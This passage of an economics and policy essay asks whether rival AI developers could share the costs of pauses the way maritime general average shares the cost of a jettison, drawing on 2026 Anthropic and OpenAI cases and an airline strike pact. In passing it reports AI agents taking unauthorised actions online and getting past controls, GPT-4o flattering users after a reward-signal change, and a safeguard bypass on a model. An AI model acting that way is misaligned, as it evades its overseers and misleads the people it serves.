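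In the model, the boxes all weigh the same, so the master lightens the ship equally by throwing any one of them overboard. AI developers do not all add equally to the danger, and the company that declares the lowest cost might well be so far behind the leaders that its pause would hardly reduce the risk. The coordinator would therefore have to compare each company's cost with the danger its pause would remove, and the companies would have reasons to misstate both.

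Developers would also have to give the coordinator real authority. Rossi (2025) describes how older compilations of maritime law increasingly required merchants to consent before the master jettisoned their goods, until the provisions were hardly usable. A government could order a pause without anyone's consent, but general average would then be a poor precedent for sharing the cost. In *Ralli v. Troop* (1895), port authorities had scuttled a ship to put out a fire in its hold. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a general average loss because the ship's master had not directed it.

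In a voluntary pause, the developer that pauses chooses itself to make the sacrifice, instead of being chosen by a master. This removes the main restraint on exaggerating declared values. Suppose one box in the example must be sacrificed. The first owner's box is worth 10, and the other two owners honestly declare 20 and 30. The table compares what the first owner ends up with when the master sacrifices the box with the lowest declared value and when she can volunteer her own.

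| First owner declares | Master takes the lowest value | She volunteers her own box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 19 | 13.77 | 13.77 |
| 21 | 4.08 | 14.79 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 22.22 |

Even when a master chooses which box to sacrifice, an owner whose box is worth 10 gains by exaggerating as long as she declares less than 20. Above that, the master takes the second owner's box, and she contributes based on her inflated figure. If she can volunteer her box, that limit disappears. By declaring 40, she receives 22.22 for a box worth 10, after her own contribution. Planning for the worst would not keep her honest either, because an owner who overstates fears that her box will stay aboard, and a company that has already decided to pause has no equivalent fear.

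Companies would be even more tempted to overstate their costs if contributions depended on something other than the declared cost, such as revenue. On a ship, one figure can determine both compensation and contribution because a jettisoned box is a total loss. But a company loses only part of its business in a pause, so a fund would probably need one figure for the loss and another for the value at stake. If a company's revenue made it responsible for 20 percent of every claim, it would keep 80 cents of each extra dollar it claimed, without paying any more when its rivals paused.

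The lack of a master also affects which companies come forward. A developer whose new model is late or disappointing loses little by holding it back, and could present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice for safety. A master throws over the least valuable goods, and choosing the smallest loss is normally right, but here the pause with the smallest loss might have happened anyway.

Anderlini and Teitelbaum compare their game with La Crema, a mutual fire insurance fund in Andorra in which homeowners declare what their houses are worth and share losses in proportion. Owners in the La Crema game do not declare exact values either, but Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Jackson showed in 2003 that they come close to the truth when there are many of them. It helps that fires strike at random, whatever the owners have declared. A pause fund would have only a few members, and each could decide when to make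 a claim, so its losses would not be random in the way fires are.

Exaggerated claims would also make the other developers less willing to take part. Danzon (1993), in *Comment on Epstein, "Holdouts, Externalities, and the Single Owner"*, models a property dispute in which one side must compensate the other. The side due compensation spends money on making its loss look larger as long as each dollar spent brings in more than a dollar. These inflated demands lead the paying side to go ahead with too few worthwhile deals. Danzon discusses property law in general, not general average, but a pause fund could fail in the same way if members voted against useful pauses because they expected inflated claims. One remedy in Danzon's paper is to compensate only claimants who have not exaggerated, though a court would then have to determine who had.

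### What audited revenue can prove

Audited accounts would solve part of the problem. They would give the fund a basis for contributions that members could not easily understate, confirm cash costs, and expose any claim for lost sales larger than the company's whole business. Statements to investors provide a further check, since a listed company that tells shareholders a delay will cost little cannot easily claim billions in losses from the fund.

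The amount of lost sales would still be open to dispute. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a month, holds back a new model for three months, and sees its revenue stay flat. The pause cost it about $0.37 billion if sales would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a month, or about $1.01 billion if they would have grown by 8 percent. Both figures fit the same audited accounts, and the company would naturally claim the larger loss. A cargo invoice is better evidence because it records a price that a buyer and a seller have already agreed on.

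Revenue is an even worse measure of the value of a technical lead. It may keep rising during a training delay while rivals catch up, in which case the accounts would show no loss. The lead's value depends on future sales and on rivals' secret work. If being first with the next model would be worth $10 billion, a delay that lowers the company's chance of being first by 5 percentage points costs it $0.5 billion. If the delay lowers that chance by 20 points, it costs $2 billion. Even after a rival has won, the accounts cannot show how much the delay lowered the company's chance.

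Verified disclosure of computing use could show that the company had stopped training, but not what the lost weeks were worth. A fund that required proof of that value would therefore pay nothing for a lost lead, while one that accepted the company's own estimate would reward exaggeration.

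## Anthropic's training delay and held releases in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model and was holding back new releases. It acted alone, and no rival had promised to pay any of the cost. Its decision is a real case on which to test general average.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explains that the company needed time to improve alignment and security for its next generation of models, including protection for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run a copy. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release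 of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, although safety and security researchers could use it immediately. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

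The delay applied to one model's pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic's existing models stayed available (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever stopped believing the last point.

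Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. The rise doesn't prove that the delay made the company more valuable, because other news could have moved the price that day. Nolan mentions weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, for example. Even so, Anthropic would have trouble persuading rivals that the announcement had cost its owners billions.

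### How much the steps slow development

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because other research and development continues. Lifland (2026) reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly.

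The estimate measures only the slowdown, and better protection against theft could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. But the estimate matters for any claim that Anthropic lost much of its technical lead. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, while two or three days is about 3 percent of it. Both figures might be defensible, since a company could reach dangerous capabilities nearly on schedule and still launch its next product six weeks late. An average adjuster would have no obvious way to choose between them.

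Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic maintained it throughout the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants lawmakers to impose on all frontier developers, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

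Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separate the industry from losing control, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise judges Anthropic's safety standards far too low, though he grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts its own interests.

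Sharing the cost might lead Anthropic to wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14. If Anthropic limits the delay to 14 days because a longer one would cost it too much relative to its rivals, payments from those rivals could make a longer delay affordable. If it does so because it is still testing the idea, payments would make little difference.

### Whether there was a common peril

A danger can be real before any incident occurs, since a ship's master can act before the ship takes on water. But a precaution against a model being stolen or misbehaving in the future would probably fail the American test of imminent peril, which is stricter than the English one.

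It is also unclear when the voyage began. The danger Anthropic described would come from a model it had not yet started to train. Seen this way, the company resembles a shipowner who keeps a ship in harbour until the hull is sound. Shipowners must take that care before sailing and cannot bill the cargo owners for it. Amodei, however, writes of a journey already under way and now at its "most treacherous stretch". If the voyage is the whole industry's development of AI, Anthropic stopped partway through it, and the cost looks more like one that everyone should share. Everyone knows when a ship left port, but a contract between AI developers would have to define the starting point, perhaps as a level of capability at which the danger becomes shared.

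Anthropic has argued that the danger is shared. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, committed it to pause if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. The same argument supports sharing costs, since every company gains when one holds back.

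But facing a common danger did not make the developers parties to a common adventure, and they had no contract that did. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed a public letter on pacing the frontier, but signing a letter about pace is very different from agreeing to pay for a competitor's delay.

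It is also unclear who would have to join the fund. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. If only American developers joined, their Chinese competitors would benefit without paying. The public would also benefit, and it has far more at stake than any developer, but it is not part of the developers' shared venture, just as the bridge in Baltimore was not part of the ship's voyage.

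### A stop in port rather than a jettison

Anthropic clearly acted intentionally, but it is harder to say whether it made an extraordinary sacrifice. Companies with valuable secrets routinely fix security flaws, and Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 in its own systems. Postponing a planned training run is less routine. But Anthropic lost nothing comparable to cargo thrown overboard, because it can use the same chips, data and plans in January that it would have used in November.

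The delay therefore resembles a stop at a port of refuge more than a jettison. During such a stop, the parties share fuel costs and the crew's wages. For a developer, the equivalent would be rent on idle chips and salaries for staff who cannot do their normal work until training begins. Lost sales would count as loss of market, and a lost lead would be an indirect loss, so the developer would bear both alone. New security measures would resemble repairs to storm damage, which the shipowner pays for and keeps.

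Suppose Firm A delays a training run and claims $3.6 billion from a fund that follows these rules.

| Firm A's loss | Claimed ($ billion) | Allowed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Salaries of staff kept waiting | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| New security and alignment work | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lost sales | 0.60 | 0 |
| Lost technical lead | 2.00 | 0 |
| Total | 3.60 | 0.60 |

The fund's four members contribute in proportion to their market value. The allowed cost is $0.6 billion and the members are worth a total of $100 billion, so each contributes 0.6 percent of its market value.

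| Firm | Value ($ billion) | Share of the cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.24 |
| B | 30 | 0.18 |
| C | 20 | 0.12 |
| D | 10 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100 | 0.60 |

Firm A has already spent the money, so it collects $0.36 billion from the other three, a tenth of what it says it lost. The payment might persuade a company that was almost willing to delay, but it would do little to persuade one that feared losing its lead.

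Market value would also be an odd measure of contributory value. If Firm A's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the announcement, as Anthropic's did, its value would become $46.4 billion and its share of the cost would be about $0.26 billion. The other firms would then pay it about $20 million less because investors had approved of the announcement.

Anthropic's other steps would produce even lower costs to share. Holding back a release mainly reduces sales, and the 14-day wait mainly slows research, which means losing technical lead. By Lifland's estimates, the wait would postpone dangerous capabilities more than the training delay would, yet a fund modelled on the Rules would pay almost nothing towards it.

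### Whether anything was idle

Even the $0.6 billion in the example assumes that chips and staff sit idle, and there is little sign that Anthropic's did. Research continued, customers kept paying for the existing models, and the company reassigned staff to other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Neither had inside evidence, but an adjuster would have to ask the first commenter's question.

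The answer would come from records of how Anthropic used its chips before and during the delay. If four-fifths of Firm A's chips had gone to other useful work and all its staff had moved to other projects, the allowed cost in the example would fall from $0.6 billion to $0.09 billion. The other firms would pay $54 million between them.

A company that moved its researchers to safety work, as Anthropic did, could claim less than one that left them waiting, which would discourage such moves. A fund could correct this by also paying the salaries of staff who move to safety work for the length of a delay. Rivals would then be paying for work that partly benefits the company doing it, and they would want a say in what counts as safety work.

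Developers can also keep using the models they hold back. In August, before the release pause, Anthropic disclosed a model that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it "heavily" for coding, work with AI agents and generating data. Unlike a merchant whose coffee is lost at sea, a developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, and an honest calculation of its loss would subtract the value of that use.

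### Proving that a pause prevented a disaster

Success is easier to see at sea than after an AI pause. When a ship is in danger and reaches port after the master throws cargo overboard, nobody can be certain that it would otherwise have sunk, but the adjuster can value the surviving property. If a developer pauses and no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one, another company's precautions may have done so, or there may have been no danger.

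A calculation shows how little the outcome reveals. Suppose an adjuster thinks there is an even chance that a pause cut the risk of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and an even chance that it had no effect. No disaster happens. That outcome had a probability of 0.99 if the pause worked and 0.98 if it did not, so the adjuster's confidence that it worked should rise from 50 percent to

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.98) = 50.3 percent.

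Now suppose that a ship is aground in a storm, with a 90 percent chance of breaking up if a jettison has no effect and a 10 percent chance if it works. The ship floats free. Starting from the same even odds, the adjuster's confidence should rise to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent.

A ship's survival is strong evidence that a rescue worked if the ship would probably have been lost otherwise. In the AI example, disaster was unlikely even without a pause, so its absence after one pause is almost no evidence that the pause worked. To become 95 percent confident that such pauses work, the adjuster would need to see nearly 300 independent ones, all without a disaster, and the members would have paid a claim for each.

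A fund could instead reward a verifiable result. Anthropic says it delayed training to reach a higher standard of security and alignment, and the outside evaluators now working inside the company could report in January whether it had. A favorable report would show that Anthropic had used the time for its stated purpose, but not that the standard was high enough, which Häggström and Mowshowitz dispute. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about whether to block a model, given the present state of risk assessment, and a fund would need the same judgments to decide whom to pay.

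The fund could also follow Rule A and cover any pause that was reasonable when the developer began it, whether or not it succeeded. But AI companies would still have their full market value after an unnecessary pause, so they would pay for it at the same rate as for one that prevented a disaster. They would therefore have good reason to insist on strong evidence of danger before a pause started.

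### OpenAI's pauses after incidents

OpenAI had much stronger evidence of danger. It paused training twice in 2026, each time after AI agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The first pause began in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

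The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety lead who said the company had completely stopped running its most capable models until it had hardened its systems further. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

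These pauses fit the port-of-refuge comparison better than Anthropic's delay does. A company that stops running its best models probably has some idle chips, at least until it finds other work for them. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference being monitored. That figure would be easy to audit, but the monitoring continues after training resumes, so it looks more like a normal running cost than an emergency expense.

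Even the length of the second pause was hard to see from outside. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and said on 23 October that training had resumed. Those announcements were four weeks apart, but according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training had restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. At a daily cost of $10 million, counting four weeks instead of 11 days would add $170 million to a claim.

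A fund's members would also need to agree in advance on when a pause should end. An earlier pause at Anthropic, which followed unauthorised actions by Claude, offers a possible model. Axios reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. The fund's members could set such criteria and stop sharing costs once the company met them. Under the November delay, Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is good enough.

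OpenAI's experience also shows that a failed precaution is easier to recognise than a successful one. The company tightened its security after the July incident, and the September incident showed that it had not done enough. If there had been no second incident, nobody could have said whether the new controls had worked or the agents had not tried to get past them.

The incidents that prove the danger would also weaken OpenAI's claim, because its own systems had failed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, which Kahn quotes, that the September incident "exposed a gap in our controls". Rivals asked to contribute could argue, as the cargo insurer did in the *Happy Aras* case, that the claimant had caused the emergency by failing to take proper care. Amodei favours a similar principle for harm caused by AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants companies to be liable when they fail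 to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault".

Anthropic was in the opposite position in November. Rivals could not blame it for an accident, but it also had no accident to show them as proof of danger. A contract could help companies in OpenAI's position by including something like the New Jason clause, which would require members to contribute unless the pausing company had failed to take proper care. The company's own incident report would then be the best evidence against it. Developers that now publish such reports voluntarily would have a financial reason to say less about what went wrong.

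## Withdrawing a released model: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. Unlike the training delays of 2026, this withdrawal affected a product already in use. A much larger withdrawal followed in June 2026, when Anthropic shut off two Claude models to comply with a government order. OpenAI's case is more useful for studying voluntary recalls and fault, while Anthropic's is more useful for studying how a recall affects sales.

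### How the flattery got through

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal, which had limited flattery.

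The weights given to the signals can determine which answers training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal carries 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 7.4 to 6.6. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards it.

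The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A trial that counts approving clicks can't show whether an answer that pleases a user will harm them later.

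OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### Switching a model back

ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company could recall the update by sending users' requests to an older version, and customers had nothing to return. The changeover took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

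A developer can also withdraw only part of what a model does. OpenAI did this when it changed the system prompt, and Anthropic later repaired its Fable 5 model with a filter that redirects certain requests to an older model. A filter usually costs far less in lost sales than a full withdrawal. Since general average covers only reasonable sacrifices, members of a pause fund could refuse to pay for a withdrawal when a filter would have been enough.

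A developer can't effectively recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but the copies on other people's computers keep working. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hosting platform Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety features removed. A developer that recalled downloadable weights would give up little and do little to protect its rivals, so a fund should pay it almost nothing. The useful time to hold back such a model is before its release.

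### What a recall costs, and whom

The two withdrawals probably imposed very different costs.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineers' time, new tests, embarrassment | Lost sales, a new filter, damage to its reputation |
| Business customers | Little, because the older version took over | Moving work to another model and checking the results |
| Individual users | A change of tone | Loss of the model, then more blocked requests |

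ChatGPT never went offline, so OpenAI probably lost few sales. Anthropic's older models also stayed available in June 2026, but its newest product was unavailable for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the repaired version wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Users therefore still bore some of the loss after the recall ended.

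Some users lose more than convenience when a model is withdrawn. Information Age reports that people who had formed relationships with GPT-4o described their distress when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and at first made older models hard to reach. Customers and users in this position would get nothing from general average because they are outside the fund, like the sugar companies in the *Dali* litigation.

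Damages for harm that a model did before its recall would not be a cost of withdrawing it. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, after eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Damages in such cases would compensate people for a defect, and the developer should not be able to pass them on to a fund.

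A company avoids most of these costs if it finds the problem before customers have the model. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes one such recall, in which OpenAI paused its staff's use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers did not have to move work in either case.

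### Repairing one's own defect

When a ship's hull springs a leak, the owner pays for the repair, a loss known as particular average. An ordinary model recall is similar, because the developer is repairing a defect that its own training introduced. The GPT-4o rollback closely fits this pattern, since OpenAI caused the model's flattery, its own users encountered it, and the company ended up with a better product, while its rivals had little at stake.

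Suppose a contract nevertheless treated the rollback as a general average act. Under Rule D and a version of the New Jason clause, rivals would have to pay unless OpenAI had failed to take proper care. To avoid paying, they would cite the missing test and the testers' warnings. OpenAI could reply that it had followed its usual process, and that a few testers' vague unease did not mean it had discovered a defect. The rivals would probably have the better case, since OpenAI knew about the risk and had no release test for it.

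The argument for sharing the cost is stronger when a flaw affects several companies' models and one company acts first. Suppose a method of bypassing safeguards works on four developers' models. Firm A discovers it, suspends its model for a week and gives the other three its test results, so that they can repair their models without suspending them. Firm A spends $30 million repairing its own model and $10 million on the tests. It also refunds $60 million to subscribers, but saves $20 million in computing costs while the model is off.

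A would pay for the repair itself, while the members would share the cost of the tests. The refunds are harder to classify, but they look more like lost freight than loss of market because a contract fixes the amount. If they were shared too, they would add $40 million, after deducting the computing costs saved, to the $10 million for the tests. If A accounted for 40 percent of the members' total value, it would bear $20 million of the $50 million total and collect $30 million from the others. But much of what the others paid for would be the warning, which A could have given them without suspending anything. To justify sharing the refunds, A would have to show that the suspension itself reduced a danger all the members faced, for instance by preventing an attack that would have led governments to restrict every developer.

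### The suspension of Fable 5

The flaw behind Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 at first seemed to be a shared one. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government forbade access by foreign nationals. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

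Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. This supports Anthropic's view that it had not been unusually careless. It also undermines any claim that withdrawing Fable 5 made others safer, because if anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the withdrawal removed very little danger. Rivals would have a reason to help pay for the first withdrawal only if the remaining models were also repaired or withdrawn soon afterwards.

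The parties also disagreed about fault, which an adjuster could not settle from invoices. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and says that outside and internal teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before release. Anthropic later wrote that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

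Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a flaw by how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A fund might pay only for flaws that reach a minimum score, but the first criterion could then make cost sharing less likely when the same method defeats every leading model. An attacker would gain little from any one model that the others did not also provide, so each flaw would score low even though the combined danger was high. To avoid this, the fund would have to measure the gain against models whose safeguards still worked.

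### Whether rivals lose or gain

A recall might affect rivals even if their own products are sound, because customers may start to distrust the whole industry. In 2007, for example, American companies recalled large numbers of toys, many because of lead paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, compared Christmas sales across types of toy and across manufacturers. The types of toy involved in the recalls lost more sales than other types did. Infant and preschool toy manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost sales, presumably because parents could not tell which toys were safe.

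The toy study shows that rivals can share a peril through reputation, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they should pay for a recall, because news of the recall may itself be what harms them. Whether a rival benefits depends on how likely an accident was and how much worse it would have been. If a recall reduces a rival's sales by 2 percent and an accident would have reduced them by 10 percent, the rival gains from the recall only when the accident was more than 20 percent likely. Below that, on sales alone, the rival would have been better off if the developer had said nothing, and it would be strange to charge it for the recall.

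The suspension of Fable 5 seems to have moved some business to a competitor. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. The share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 percent.

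It is hard to say how much of this the suspension caused. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would surely have won customers anyway. The estimated loss also depends on the starting week. In the last full week of June, OpenRouter handled about 32 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), of which Anthropic's models handled 5.63 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, its models would have handled about 1 trillion more. But Fable 5's launch had raised that share from 19.1 percent the week before. Measured from that earlier week, the loss is about half a trillion tokens. A claim for diverted revenue could therefore double depending on which of the two weeks the adjuster chose.

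Among American businesses, however, the share paying Anthropic rose. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses data on companies' payments, found that 42.4 percent of businesses paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 percentage points from May, while OpenAI's share was nearly flat. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports a further rise for Anthropic to 43.5 percent in July. The two sets of figures can both be right, because Ramp counts a company as a customer however much it spends. A company that moved half its work to GLM and kept its Anthropic account would not change the figure. Of the businesses that used services offering many companies' models, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic, so customers apparently moved some work without leaving.

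Investors' fears would be an even less reliable basis for a claim. After the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its public offering before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to about 78 percent. Anthropic went public in November 2026. A fund that had compensated it in June for the expected delay would have paid for a loss that never happened. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar government actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

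Competitors may share risks from governments more directly than risks from customers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. If one company's prompt voluntary recall made such orders less likely for everyone, the others would have a clear financial reason to help pay for it.

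### When a government orders the recall

A recall under a government order would not qualify as a general average act, because the company is obeying the law rather than choosing to make a sacrifice. The claim in *Ralli v. Troop* failed for a similar reason. Anthropic's case is slightly more complicated because the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It chose to include Americans, but it did so to comply with the order, not to protect other developers.

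Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these provisions from 2 August 2026. Neither the Commission nor the developer can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

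Before making a formal request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A developer that withdraws its model during the dialogue has not yet received a request, but it knows that one may follow and that it could be fined for refusing. This makes it hard to decide whether a fund should pay. If the fund paid for every withdrawal made before a formal request, developers would have a reason to act early, but a developer that expected to lose its model anyway could withdraw it the day before the request and make its rivals contribute to its losses. The members could instead exclude any withdrawal made after the dialogue opens, but some genuine sacrifices would then go unpaid, and a developer unsure whether its model was dangerous would have less reason to withdraw it before the Commission decided.

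## The US airlines' strike pact: rivals hand over diverted revenue

From 1958 to 1978, a group of American airlines had an agreement called the Mutual Aid Pact. When a strike grounded one member, many of its passengers bought tickets from the others, which then passed the profit from those sales back to it. The pact is a working precedent for returning diverted revenue to a firm that pauses.

### How the pact worked

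The pact's six founders were American, Capital, Eastern, Pan American, TWA and United. The machinists' union had shut Capital down in October 1958 and was threatening TWA and Eastern. Time's *Aviation United Front* reported that Capital was losing $50,000 a day in operating revenue and that its competitors would cover the loss.

Each airline still flying calculated the extra revenue the strike had brought it, subtracted the cost of carrying the extra passengers and paid the rest to the struck airline. If a rival took in an extra $1 million and spent $600,000 to earn it, it handed over a "windfall payment" of $400,000, which left it with as much money as if the strike had never happened. Bazelon (1974), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Air Line Pilots Association International, Petitioner, v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, accepted that such payments were no added burden,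 because the payer gave up only profits it could not otherwise have expected.

The pact's members also faced something like a common peril. According to Cimini (1971), *Airline Experience under the Railway Labor Act*, a history published by the US Labor Department, a wage settlement at one airline usually affected the others, and unions used "divide-and-conquer tactics" against them. An airline that resisted a wage claim was therefore partly protecting its rivals from higher wage costs.

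A struck airline received little in windfall payments if its passengers stayed at home or chose an airline outside the pact. In March 1962 the members added a guaranteed minimum. If windfall payments came to less than 25 percent of the normal operating expenses of the services the strike had shut down, the other members made up the difference in proportion to their revenue. In 1969 they raised it to 50 percent for the first two weeks of a strike, with the minimum falling in stages to 35 percent after four weeks.

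Suppose the grounded services normally cost $1 million a day to run and windfall payments bring in $300,000 a day. Under the 1962 terms, the struck airline gets nothing more, because the windfall payments already cover over 25 percent of that cost. Under the 1969 terms, the other members add $200,000 a day during the first two weeks. The pact capped each member's annual supplemental payments at 0.5 percent of its previous year's revenue, and later at 1 percent, but it did not cap windfall payments.

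The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated fares and routes, approved the pact on 20 May 1959. Board approval exempted the pact from antitrust law. The Board rejected one provision, under which a struck airline would have steered its passengers towards other members. Time reported that the Board wanted those passengers to be able to choose among all available airlines. In 1973 the Board also approved the higher benefits, overruling its own administrative law judge, and Bazelon's court upheld that decision.

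### Who collected and who paid

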